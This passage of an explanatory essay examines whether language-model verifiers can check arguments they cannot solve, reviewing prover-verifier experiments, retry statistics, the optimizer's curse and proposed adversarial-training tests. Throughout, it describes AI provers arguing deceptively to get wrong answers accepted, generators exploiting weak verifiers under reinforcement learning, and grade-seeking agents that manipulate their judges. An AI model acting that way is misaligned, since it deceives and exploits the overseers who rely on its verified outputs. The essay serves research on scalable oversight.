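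The same two models did far worse on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. When Sonnet argued honestly, Haiku accepted 32 percent of Sonnet's wrong answers and only 25 percent of its right ones, so Haiku's approval was no sign that an answer was correct. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. Approval was more informative with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as prover and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, but Gemini still accepted 37 percent of wrong answers, along with 74 percent of right ones.

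The deception tests cover only two ways of instructing a prover. Unlike Kirchner's sneaky provers, which practised against their verifiers, Sonnet could not practise against Haiku, and it defended only one wrong answer to each question. With practice, it might have found arguments that Haiku would accept much more often.

### Five hundred tries

Leike tolerated rejections because the generator can do the work again. But every new try is another chance for a wrong argument to pass. Suppose the verifier accepts 1 percent of wrong arguments, independently each time. The chance that it rejects 500 in a row is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, so at least one passes about 99 percent of the time. At Haiku's rate of 9.1 percent, 32 independent tries would give a generator a 95 percent chance of getting a wrong argument accepted.

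Repeated tries can lead a verifier to accept more wrong answers even when the prover is honest. Sedoc and colleagues ran a version of their protocol on GPQA Diamond in which a rejected prover could start again with a summary of its failed attempts. The verifier accepted an unchanged answer on 79.8 percent of questions, up from 54.5 percent, but the share of those answers that were correct fell from 93.5 to 88.6 percent. Accepted right answers rose from 101 to 140, and accepted wrong answers rose from 7 to 18. The extra computing power improved recall, as Leike expected, but somewhat reduced precision.

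The figure of 500 tries assumes that the tries are independent. If they aren't, the real number may be higher or lower. If the verifier rejects every wrong argument about one question and accepts every wrong argument about another, more tries at the first question will not help the generator. But if the generator learns from each rejection, its later tries are more likely to succeed than its first. Reinforcement learning produces this improvement automatically, so a weakness in the verifier that affects one argument in a thousand at the start of training may affect most of them by the end.

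A supervisor using Freivalds' test can protect herself by running sixteen independent tests instead of seven, which takes little extra computation. Each test has at least a one-half chance of catching any wrong product, whoever wrote it, so a wrong product passes all sixteen with probability at most 1 in 65,536. Even if 500 people each submitted a wrong product, the chance that any of them would succeed is below 1 percent.

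Nobody knows a comparable figure for a memo about class sizes, and a second reading may miss the same flaws as the first. Zhang and colleagues also prove their guarantee only for one review of one fixed claim. They state that it does not limit the error over repeated cycles of revision and review, which is how most people would want to use a verifier.

The supervisor can still limit the number of tries. If she allows five, and each wrong argument has an independent 1 percent chance of passing the verifier, the chance that a wrong one gets through is about 5 percent. Such a limit makes sense for a few important decisions, provided the generator has not already practised on a copy of the verifier. It offers no protection in training, where the generator has to make thousands of attempts to learn.

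### Persuasive proposals may outnumber correct ones

In the 2022 exchange that included the dispute about ciphers, Wentworth also made a more general argument that approval is a poor guide to quality. He asked readers to imagine every possible ten-page document. Some would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator, and some of those would actually be good. He argued that being good is a further complicated condition, and that in a huge space each such condition makes the set of remaining documents exponentially smaller. He concluded that proposals that only look good must vastly outnumber those that are also good.

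Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers. Of all texts 10,000 bits long, perhaps 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. A system that picked a promising proposal at random would find a correct one about once in 10^30 tries. A longer review would reduce the number that look promising, perhaps to 2^150 if an expert thought about each one for five years, but there would still be about 10^15 of them for every correct one.

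Christiano replied that the argument would apply equally to people. If it worked, almost everything people wrote when trying to produce convincing alignment research would be persuasive but bad, which he called "kind of true and kind of not true". He thought it would be more informative to consider handing work to sociopathic people, who want approval and don't care whether the work is good. He agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier when the review is short. But if the review is long and well-informed critics point out holes, he expected that doing good work would soon become the easier way to pass, depending on the kind of work.

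Wentworth distinguished people from AI systems because a person who writes a proposal has some access to the thinking behind it and can trust the process as well as the result. She can also show that thinking to others, and a person finds it harder to fake a whole line of thought than a conclusion. An AI system's reasoning might be so unlike a person's that it would find it easier to invent a human-sounding line of thought than to follow one. Christiano was still unconvinced by an argument that implies better evaluation hardly helps until it is nearly perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was a central point of disagreement.

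Generators do not pick at random from the arguments that pass, so the outcome depends on which kind of argument a generator is likely to find, not just on how many of each kind would pass. Far more flawed proofs than correct ones would get past a tired marker, but a student who understands the theorem will usually write a correct one. Wentworth's heuristic also assumes that being good is largely a separate condition from looking good. That assumption fails for sudoku, where every completed grid that passes inspection is correct. The two men disagreed about how large the gap is between looking good and being good for alignment proposals.

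The argument is stronger when a generator selects only for approval. It may start out writing mostly honest work, as a model trained on human text might, but the harder it optimizes for approval, the less its starting point matters. Kirchner and colleagues saw this happen with provers rewarded only for convincing the verifier. Against weak verifiers, the provers improved at first, then found an exploit, and their accuracy fell below 20 percent. After the first round, provers trained against the verifier with one hundredth of their compute found no exploit in 8,000 steps. Wrong solutions that would have fooled that verifier probably existed, but the training did not reach them.

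One participant in the exchange concluded from this that if a model imitates existing alignment research and nobody rewards it for winning approval, its work should be about as trustworthy as the work it imitates. But imitation alone does not push the model to do better than the people it imitates.

### Agents that search for a good grade

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, went further in 2022 and argued that developers should avoid designs that need a robust verifier. He was thinking of AI systems in which one part proposes plans solely to get high grades from another part. Such a system searches for plans that fool the grader. Turner did not expect anyone to find a grading rule that could withstand this search, even for a goal as simple as making diamonds.

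He illustrated the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. At first the two behave alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously approves of plans that involve spending time near him. So he works a little less and spends more time with the teacher. A sufficiently clever version of this child would look for whatever argument or strange sequence of actions would get her highest approval, regardless of whether it involved schoolwork, while the first child has no reason to do so.

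Part of the problem is what decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, she tends to pick one she has overestimated. If all plans are equally good and her errors are normally distributed, she will overrate the best-looking of three plans by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9. The increase is fairly slow, and Turner agrees that a person choosing between three research projects has little to fear. The danger is much greater if some plans produce enormous errors, for example by manipulating the person who judges them, because a wide enough search will find those plans.

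Turner objects to agents that aim at the grade, but not to developers using grades in training to produce an agent that cares about diamonds or hard work for its own sake. A verifier with a few weaknesses could be good enough for this, because the finished agent would not want to exploit them. But the two children behave alike at first, so a developer needs some way to tell which kind of agent she has trained. If the evidence is an argument from the agent itself, she must again judge an informal argument.

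One commenter objected to Turner's view at the time, pointing out that an agent with its own values is also dangerous if those values are slightly wrong, since it may compete with people for resources. Another thought Turner had shown only that simple graders fail when nobody updates them and they must evaluate an enormous range of plans. If so, partial robustness could still be enough for a system that considers a modest number of ordinary plans.

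### When one error is too many

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does. In the retry experiment by Sedoc and colleagues, the single-attempt protocol accepted 101 right answers and 7 wrong ones, and the version with retries accepted 140 right and 18 wrong. Suppose each right answer is worth one unit and each wrong one does c units of harm. Retrying is better only if c is below about 3.5, and if c is above 14.4, neither version is worth using. A company that wants suggestions for an internal search tool might accept a fairly high error rate that would be unacceptable in a hospital choosing treatments, unless doctors checked the answers again.

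People can most easily tolerate a verifier's errors when they will notice them and can undo them. If a verifier wrongly accepts an AI system's change to a program, the change may crash a test server, but the programmer can restore the old version and repair the weakness in the verifier that the crash revealed. Errors are riskier than they seem when training a model on a verifier's verdicts. No single verdict matters much, but the model may learn the verifier's mistakes before anyone notices them.

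Suppose a supervisor has to approve 1,000 plans from a system that might be trying to deceive her, and approving a single bad one would be disastrous, with no chance to learn from the mistake. If every plan could be bad, keeping the total risk below 1 percent means that the chance of wrongly approving each one has to be about 1 in 100,000. To be 95 percent confident of that rate from tests alone, she would have to judge about 300,000 deceptive arguments in a row without approving any. Those arguments would also have to be as convincing as the ones the system would use when it mattered. The deception tests on Haiku used 396 arguments, and 30 of them passed.

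Sometimes a supervisor can turn an irreversible decision into a reversible one. A school district unsure about a memo recommending smaller classes can try them in two schools before hiring teachers for every school. If approving the trial was a mistake, the district loses only a year and two schools' budgets. A supervisor can't do this with a plan that would work as promised on a small scale and fail only once people could no longer stop it.

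## How closely checking tracks solving in current language models

Experiments can partly answer how rarely a verifier can be fooled when it cannot do the task itself. If the equivalence claim is true, such a verifier is never fully robust. This strict claim is nearly impossible to test. A model could judge 9,999 of 10,000 arguments correctly, solve none of the problems, and still fit the claim because of its one error.

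The claim becomes testable if we also assume that robustness and solving ability grow together, an assumption its supporters would probably accept. It then predicts that models will be bad at checking solutions to problems they cannot solve, and that training a verifier to be more robust will make it better at solving, even without any reward for solving.

### Recognising a route without finding one

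A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. To check a proposed route, a reader only has to confirm that it includes each point once and that a line joins each point to the next. Finding such a route is much harder, and no known method is fast for every network.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on pairs of routes through a network, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. The same model served as verifier and generator. It scored a route by how much more likely it was to write that route than before training. On new networks, it gave the correct route the higher score in 99.3 percent of pairs. When it had to write a route itself, it never produced a correct one, even for networks it had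 trained on.

The paper also proves a theorem that explains this. Let π(y) be the trained model's probability of writing answer y, and π₀(y) the original model's. The score of y is β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where β is a constant. The theorem shows that every right answer can outscore every wrong one by at least δ even if the model's total chance of writing a right answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ/β is 3, that factor is about 20, so a model that originally found a right route once in a trillion attempts might still find one only once in 50 billion. The theorem covers every wrong answer, including any that an adversary might choose, whereas the experiment tested only a sample.

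So learning to verify does not always require learning to solve. But a Hamiltonian cycle, like a completed sudoku, contains all the evidence a verifier needs, and the equivalence claim is about arguments that leave some of that evidence out.

A study of tax questions comes a little closer to informal arguments. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave models 91 tax cases and altered versions that contained contradictions. Two models that answered without step-by-step reasoning were poor at working out the tax. When asked to solve a contradictory case, they declined to answer only 7.4 and 43.2 percent of the time. When asked to judge whether the case was consistent, those figures rose to 70.7 and 78.4 percent. A reader doesn't need to know any tax law to notice that a case lists two different incomes for the same person. However, the required answer format left these models little room for arithmetic,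 so they may have been better at solving than their scores suggest.

### Frontier models mark their own proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on informal mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 problems from recent olympiads. The researchers kept 200 solutions, and experts spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps in them. The experts marked 58 percent of the steps as right, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked support or relied on an earlier mistake.

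Each model then graded its own steps. On all but a few problems, the share of steps it judged correctly was larger than the share it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the generator it checks.

The comparison is a weak test, though, because a model can mark its steps more accurately than it writes them and still miss most of its mistakes. A model that marked every step "correct" would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly, so its scores for writing and marking would be equal. To score higher at marking, it only has to flag more bad steps than good ones. If six of its ten steps are right and it flags one of the four bad steps and no good ones, it scores 60 percent at writing and 70 percent at marking.

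The same study also has evidence for the equivalence claim. The researchers tested 29 verifiers, and the weak ones approved almost everything. The published scores for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98 percent of correct steps but caught only about 10 percent of wrong ones. The verifiers' ranking roughly matched their ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may need a basic level of solving ability. Ospanov's olympiad study also supports this link, since models marked less accurately without a reference solution.

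### What makes a solution hard to check

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the effects of problem difficulty, generator strength and verifier strength on verification. They tested 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and verifier, on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, and a verifier's strength by how often it solved problems on its own.

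Verifiers rejected more right answers on harder problems, but they did not consistently accept more wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a verifier that rejected 49 percent of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of right answers to the easiest quarter.

Case studies by Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happens because verifiers often write their own solution and compare it with the one they are judging. If their own solution is wrong, they will usually reject the other one, whether or not it is correct. That would produce many false alarms on hard problems without reducing the number of errors caught. If this explanation is correct, the equivalence claim describes how these models often check answers. It doesn't follow that they have to check this way, since a model may solve the problem simply because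 its training made it good at solving.

Verifiers caught far fewer errors when the generator was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B, although neither set was written to deceive. The weaker generator's solutions often contradicted themselves, while the stronger generator tended to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

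The effect of a verifier's own solving ability depended on the difficulty of the problem. On medium-difficulty problems, better solvers were better verifiers, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics, verification accuracy rose a little with solving ability and then levelled off at about 65 percent, against 50 percent for guessing. On hard knowledge and reasoning questions, it hardly rose at all. The results on medium problems fit the prediction that models check badly what they cannot solve, but even the better solvers were poor verifiers of hard problems.

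In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and again found that better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall. But better solvers were also more likely than weak solvers to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, such as other sizes of Qwen3, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Models that make the same mistakes when solving will probably miss them when checking, so solving ability helps a verifier most when its mistakes differ from the generator's. Shared mistakes may also explain why the verifier as large as its prover did not become more robust in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues.

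### Recognising a fact without recalling it

Questions of fact allow a cleaner comparison, because the verifier has no argument to follow and little to work out. *The Future of Facts* trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, with ten paraphrases of each. After each pass through the data, it tested whether the models could state a fact, and whether they accepted the true version and rejected a false one.

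Every model learned to verify the facts before it could state them. With very little exposure, a model could do neither, and with a lot of exposure, most models could do both. Phi-4 Mini, a small model, was still better at verifying the facts than stating them when training ended. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the gap between verifying and stating reopened, because the models lost the ability to state the original facts much faster than the ability to verify them.

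Commercial models showed the same pattern with real facts. GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score for about half of a sample of professional basketball games from around 2013. It accepted the correct score 80 percent of the time and rejected an altered one 88 percent of the time, for an average accuracy of 84 percent. Even if it made no mistakes on the games whose scores it could give, it must have been right about 68 percent of the time on the others, so it could partly verify scores that it could not produce.

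However, this gap depends on the verifier's mistakes. Suppose each team could plausibly have scored any of 60 totals, which allows 3,600 results. A verifier that wrongly accepts 12 percent of them would approve about 430 wrong results along with the right one, and would be no use for finding the score. If the verifier rejected every wrong result, a program could easily find the score by submitting all 3,600. As with multiple-choice questions, a fully robust verifier would nearly be a solver here, even though the ordinary test shows a large gap.

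How well models check answers also depends on which wrong answers they see. In one test, models judged whether a song had held a certain place in the American charts in a certain week. They were less likely to reject a song that had held that place a week earlier or later than a random song from the top ten. A generator that picked its false answers carefully would therefore fool these models more often than one would expect from their average scores. After training on an invented answer to a question in place of the original, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both as correct.

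### Verifiers that run out of knowledge

An argument helps only if the verifier knows enough to question it. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet's answers were no more likely to be right when Haiku approved them, but Sedoc and colleagues got different results with stronger pairs of models. The table compares answers that the verifier accepted unchanged with all other answers.

| Prover and verifier | Right among accepted answers | Right among the others |
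|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The middle pair's verdicts were also close to useless. Sedoc and colleagues attribute the weaker verifiers' poor verdicts to a lack of knowledge, as we would expect if the equivalence claim were true. But both the prover and the verifier change from row to row, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the verifier's knowledge.

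The strongest pair also did much better in some subjects than in others. In mathematics, 77 percent of the answers that Gemini accepted were right, compared with 28 percent of those it did not accept. In engineering, 31 percent of the accepted answers were right, compared with 56 percent of the others, but there were only 25 engineering questions.

GPT-5.4-mini judged arguments by the larger GPT-5.4 on 93 chemistry questions from GPQA Diamond. It accepted only about 15 answers, all of them right, and rejected about 42 other right ones. The absence of wrong answers among those it accepted seems to contradict the equivalence claim. Sedoc and colleagues point out that a verifier that doesn't know the answer can still catch a wrong sign or a step that doesn't follow. But GPT-5.4-mini may have accepted mainly answers it could have worked out itself.

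### Choosing the best of several stories

Open-ended work has no answer key, so researchers have to define the gap differently. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had small models write several stories from one prompt, compare them in pairs and choose the best. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with others. The chosen story won more often than a single random one. Its advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

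This shows that the models could tell better stories from worse ones, but it is a modest kind of gap between checking and solving. The model had written the winning story itself, so the result doesn't show that it could recognise a story better than any it could write. A judge only slightly better than chance would also gain from having more stories to choose from.

The model's judgement was still useful in training. Motwani and colleagues rewarded the 4-billion-parameter model for stories that a frozen copy of it preferred, and added a new criterion every 100 steps. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time. When a judge instead scored stories against a fixed list of criteria, the stories soon stopped improving but their scores kept rising. A model can therefore be better on average at judging stories than at writing them, and still be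 easy to exploit as a judge.

### Training a model only to verify

The prediction about training has had one fairly direct test. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) to judge whether their own solutions to math problems were correct, without rewarding them for solving the problems. For comparison, they trained copies of the models only to solve problems, then tested both groups on six other problem sets.

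| Model size | Average accuracy after training to solve | Average accuracy after training to verify |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training to verify improved solving about as much as training to solve did, but the reverse did not hold. When judging another model's solutions, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 46 to 62 percent after training to verify but stayed at 46 percent after training to solve. Training to solve made the 3-billion-parameter model a worse judge. These models could therefore become better solvers without becoming better verifiers. This is consistent with the equivalence claim, which concerns only what a verifier needs.

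The improvement in solving was small, however. After the smallest model was trained to verify, its score on a set of 500 problems rose from 52.2 to 55.2 percent, a gain of 15 problems. The researchers scored the most common of its 32 answers to each problem. On two other sets the gains were 3.4 and 1.9 percentage points, and on a fourth there was none. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) found a similar effect in a model that handles images as well as text. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only for judging which of two responses was better also improved its own responses on many tasks.

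Such results fit the equivalence claim, but they have another explanation. If a model judges a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, rewarding correct verdicts also indirectly rewards correct solving. The models would then have become better at solving because of how they checked solutions, and a verifier that used another method might not become better at solving.

### The missing experiment

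Nearly all of these studies tested verifiers on ordinary mistakes that generators made while trying to answer correctly, or on wrong answers that researchers had made up. They therefore measure the average generator–verifier gap. The equivalence claim concerns the gap that would remain if a verifier had to reject every wrong argument, including those written to fool it, and that gap could be much smaller. *Checking the Checkers* notes that researchers measure most verifiers on a fixed set of outputs, whereas in training a verifier faces a generator that keeps changing. Those measurements may understate how often the generator finds verifier errors it can exploit, although nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

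The correlations are also weak evidence that checking depends on solving, because larger and better trained models tend to be better at most things. Solving and checking would therefore improve together even if neither depended on the other.

A better test would make a verifier more robust on purpose and see whether its solving improves. Researchers already have suitable training methods. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained a critic against a "sneaky generator" that turned correct steps into subtly wrong ones, which raised the critic's accuracy on a standard test of finding errors from 70.8 to 77.7 percent. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), the generator earns a point for each wrong step that the verifier accepts and loses one for writing a correct step. Either method could be part of an experiment like this:

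1. Measure how many problems a model solves without help, using problems that will not appear in its training.
2. Train it as a verifier against a generator that earns rewards for wrong arguments that pass.
3. Freeze the verifier and train new generators to fool it, to confirm that it has become more robust.
4. Measure its solving again on the problems from the first step.
5. Do the same with a copy of the model that received equally long training on ordinary mistakes.

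The problems must be new because the training labels reveal which answers are right. New generators matter because the verifier may have learned only the patterns in the output of the one it trained against. The copy is needed because even training on ordinary mistakes can improve solving a little, as it did for the models trained to judge their own solutions.

If the more robust verifier solved no more problems than the copy, that would count against the equivalence claim, and heavily so if the verifier resisted strong attacks on problems it could not solve. If it solved more, the result would fit the claim without proving it, because the model might have learned to solve problems only because that was the easiest way to resist deception. Repeating the experiment with models of different sizes would help settle this, since a single robust verifier that could not solve the problems would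 be a counterexample to the assumption that robust checking and solving improve together.

A model trained for thousands of steps to write verdicts may fail to solve a problem in the final test because it has lost the habit of writing solutions. Researchers could first give both models the same short refresher in solving, with too few examples to teach them anything new.
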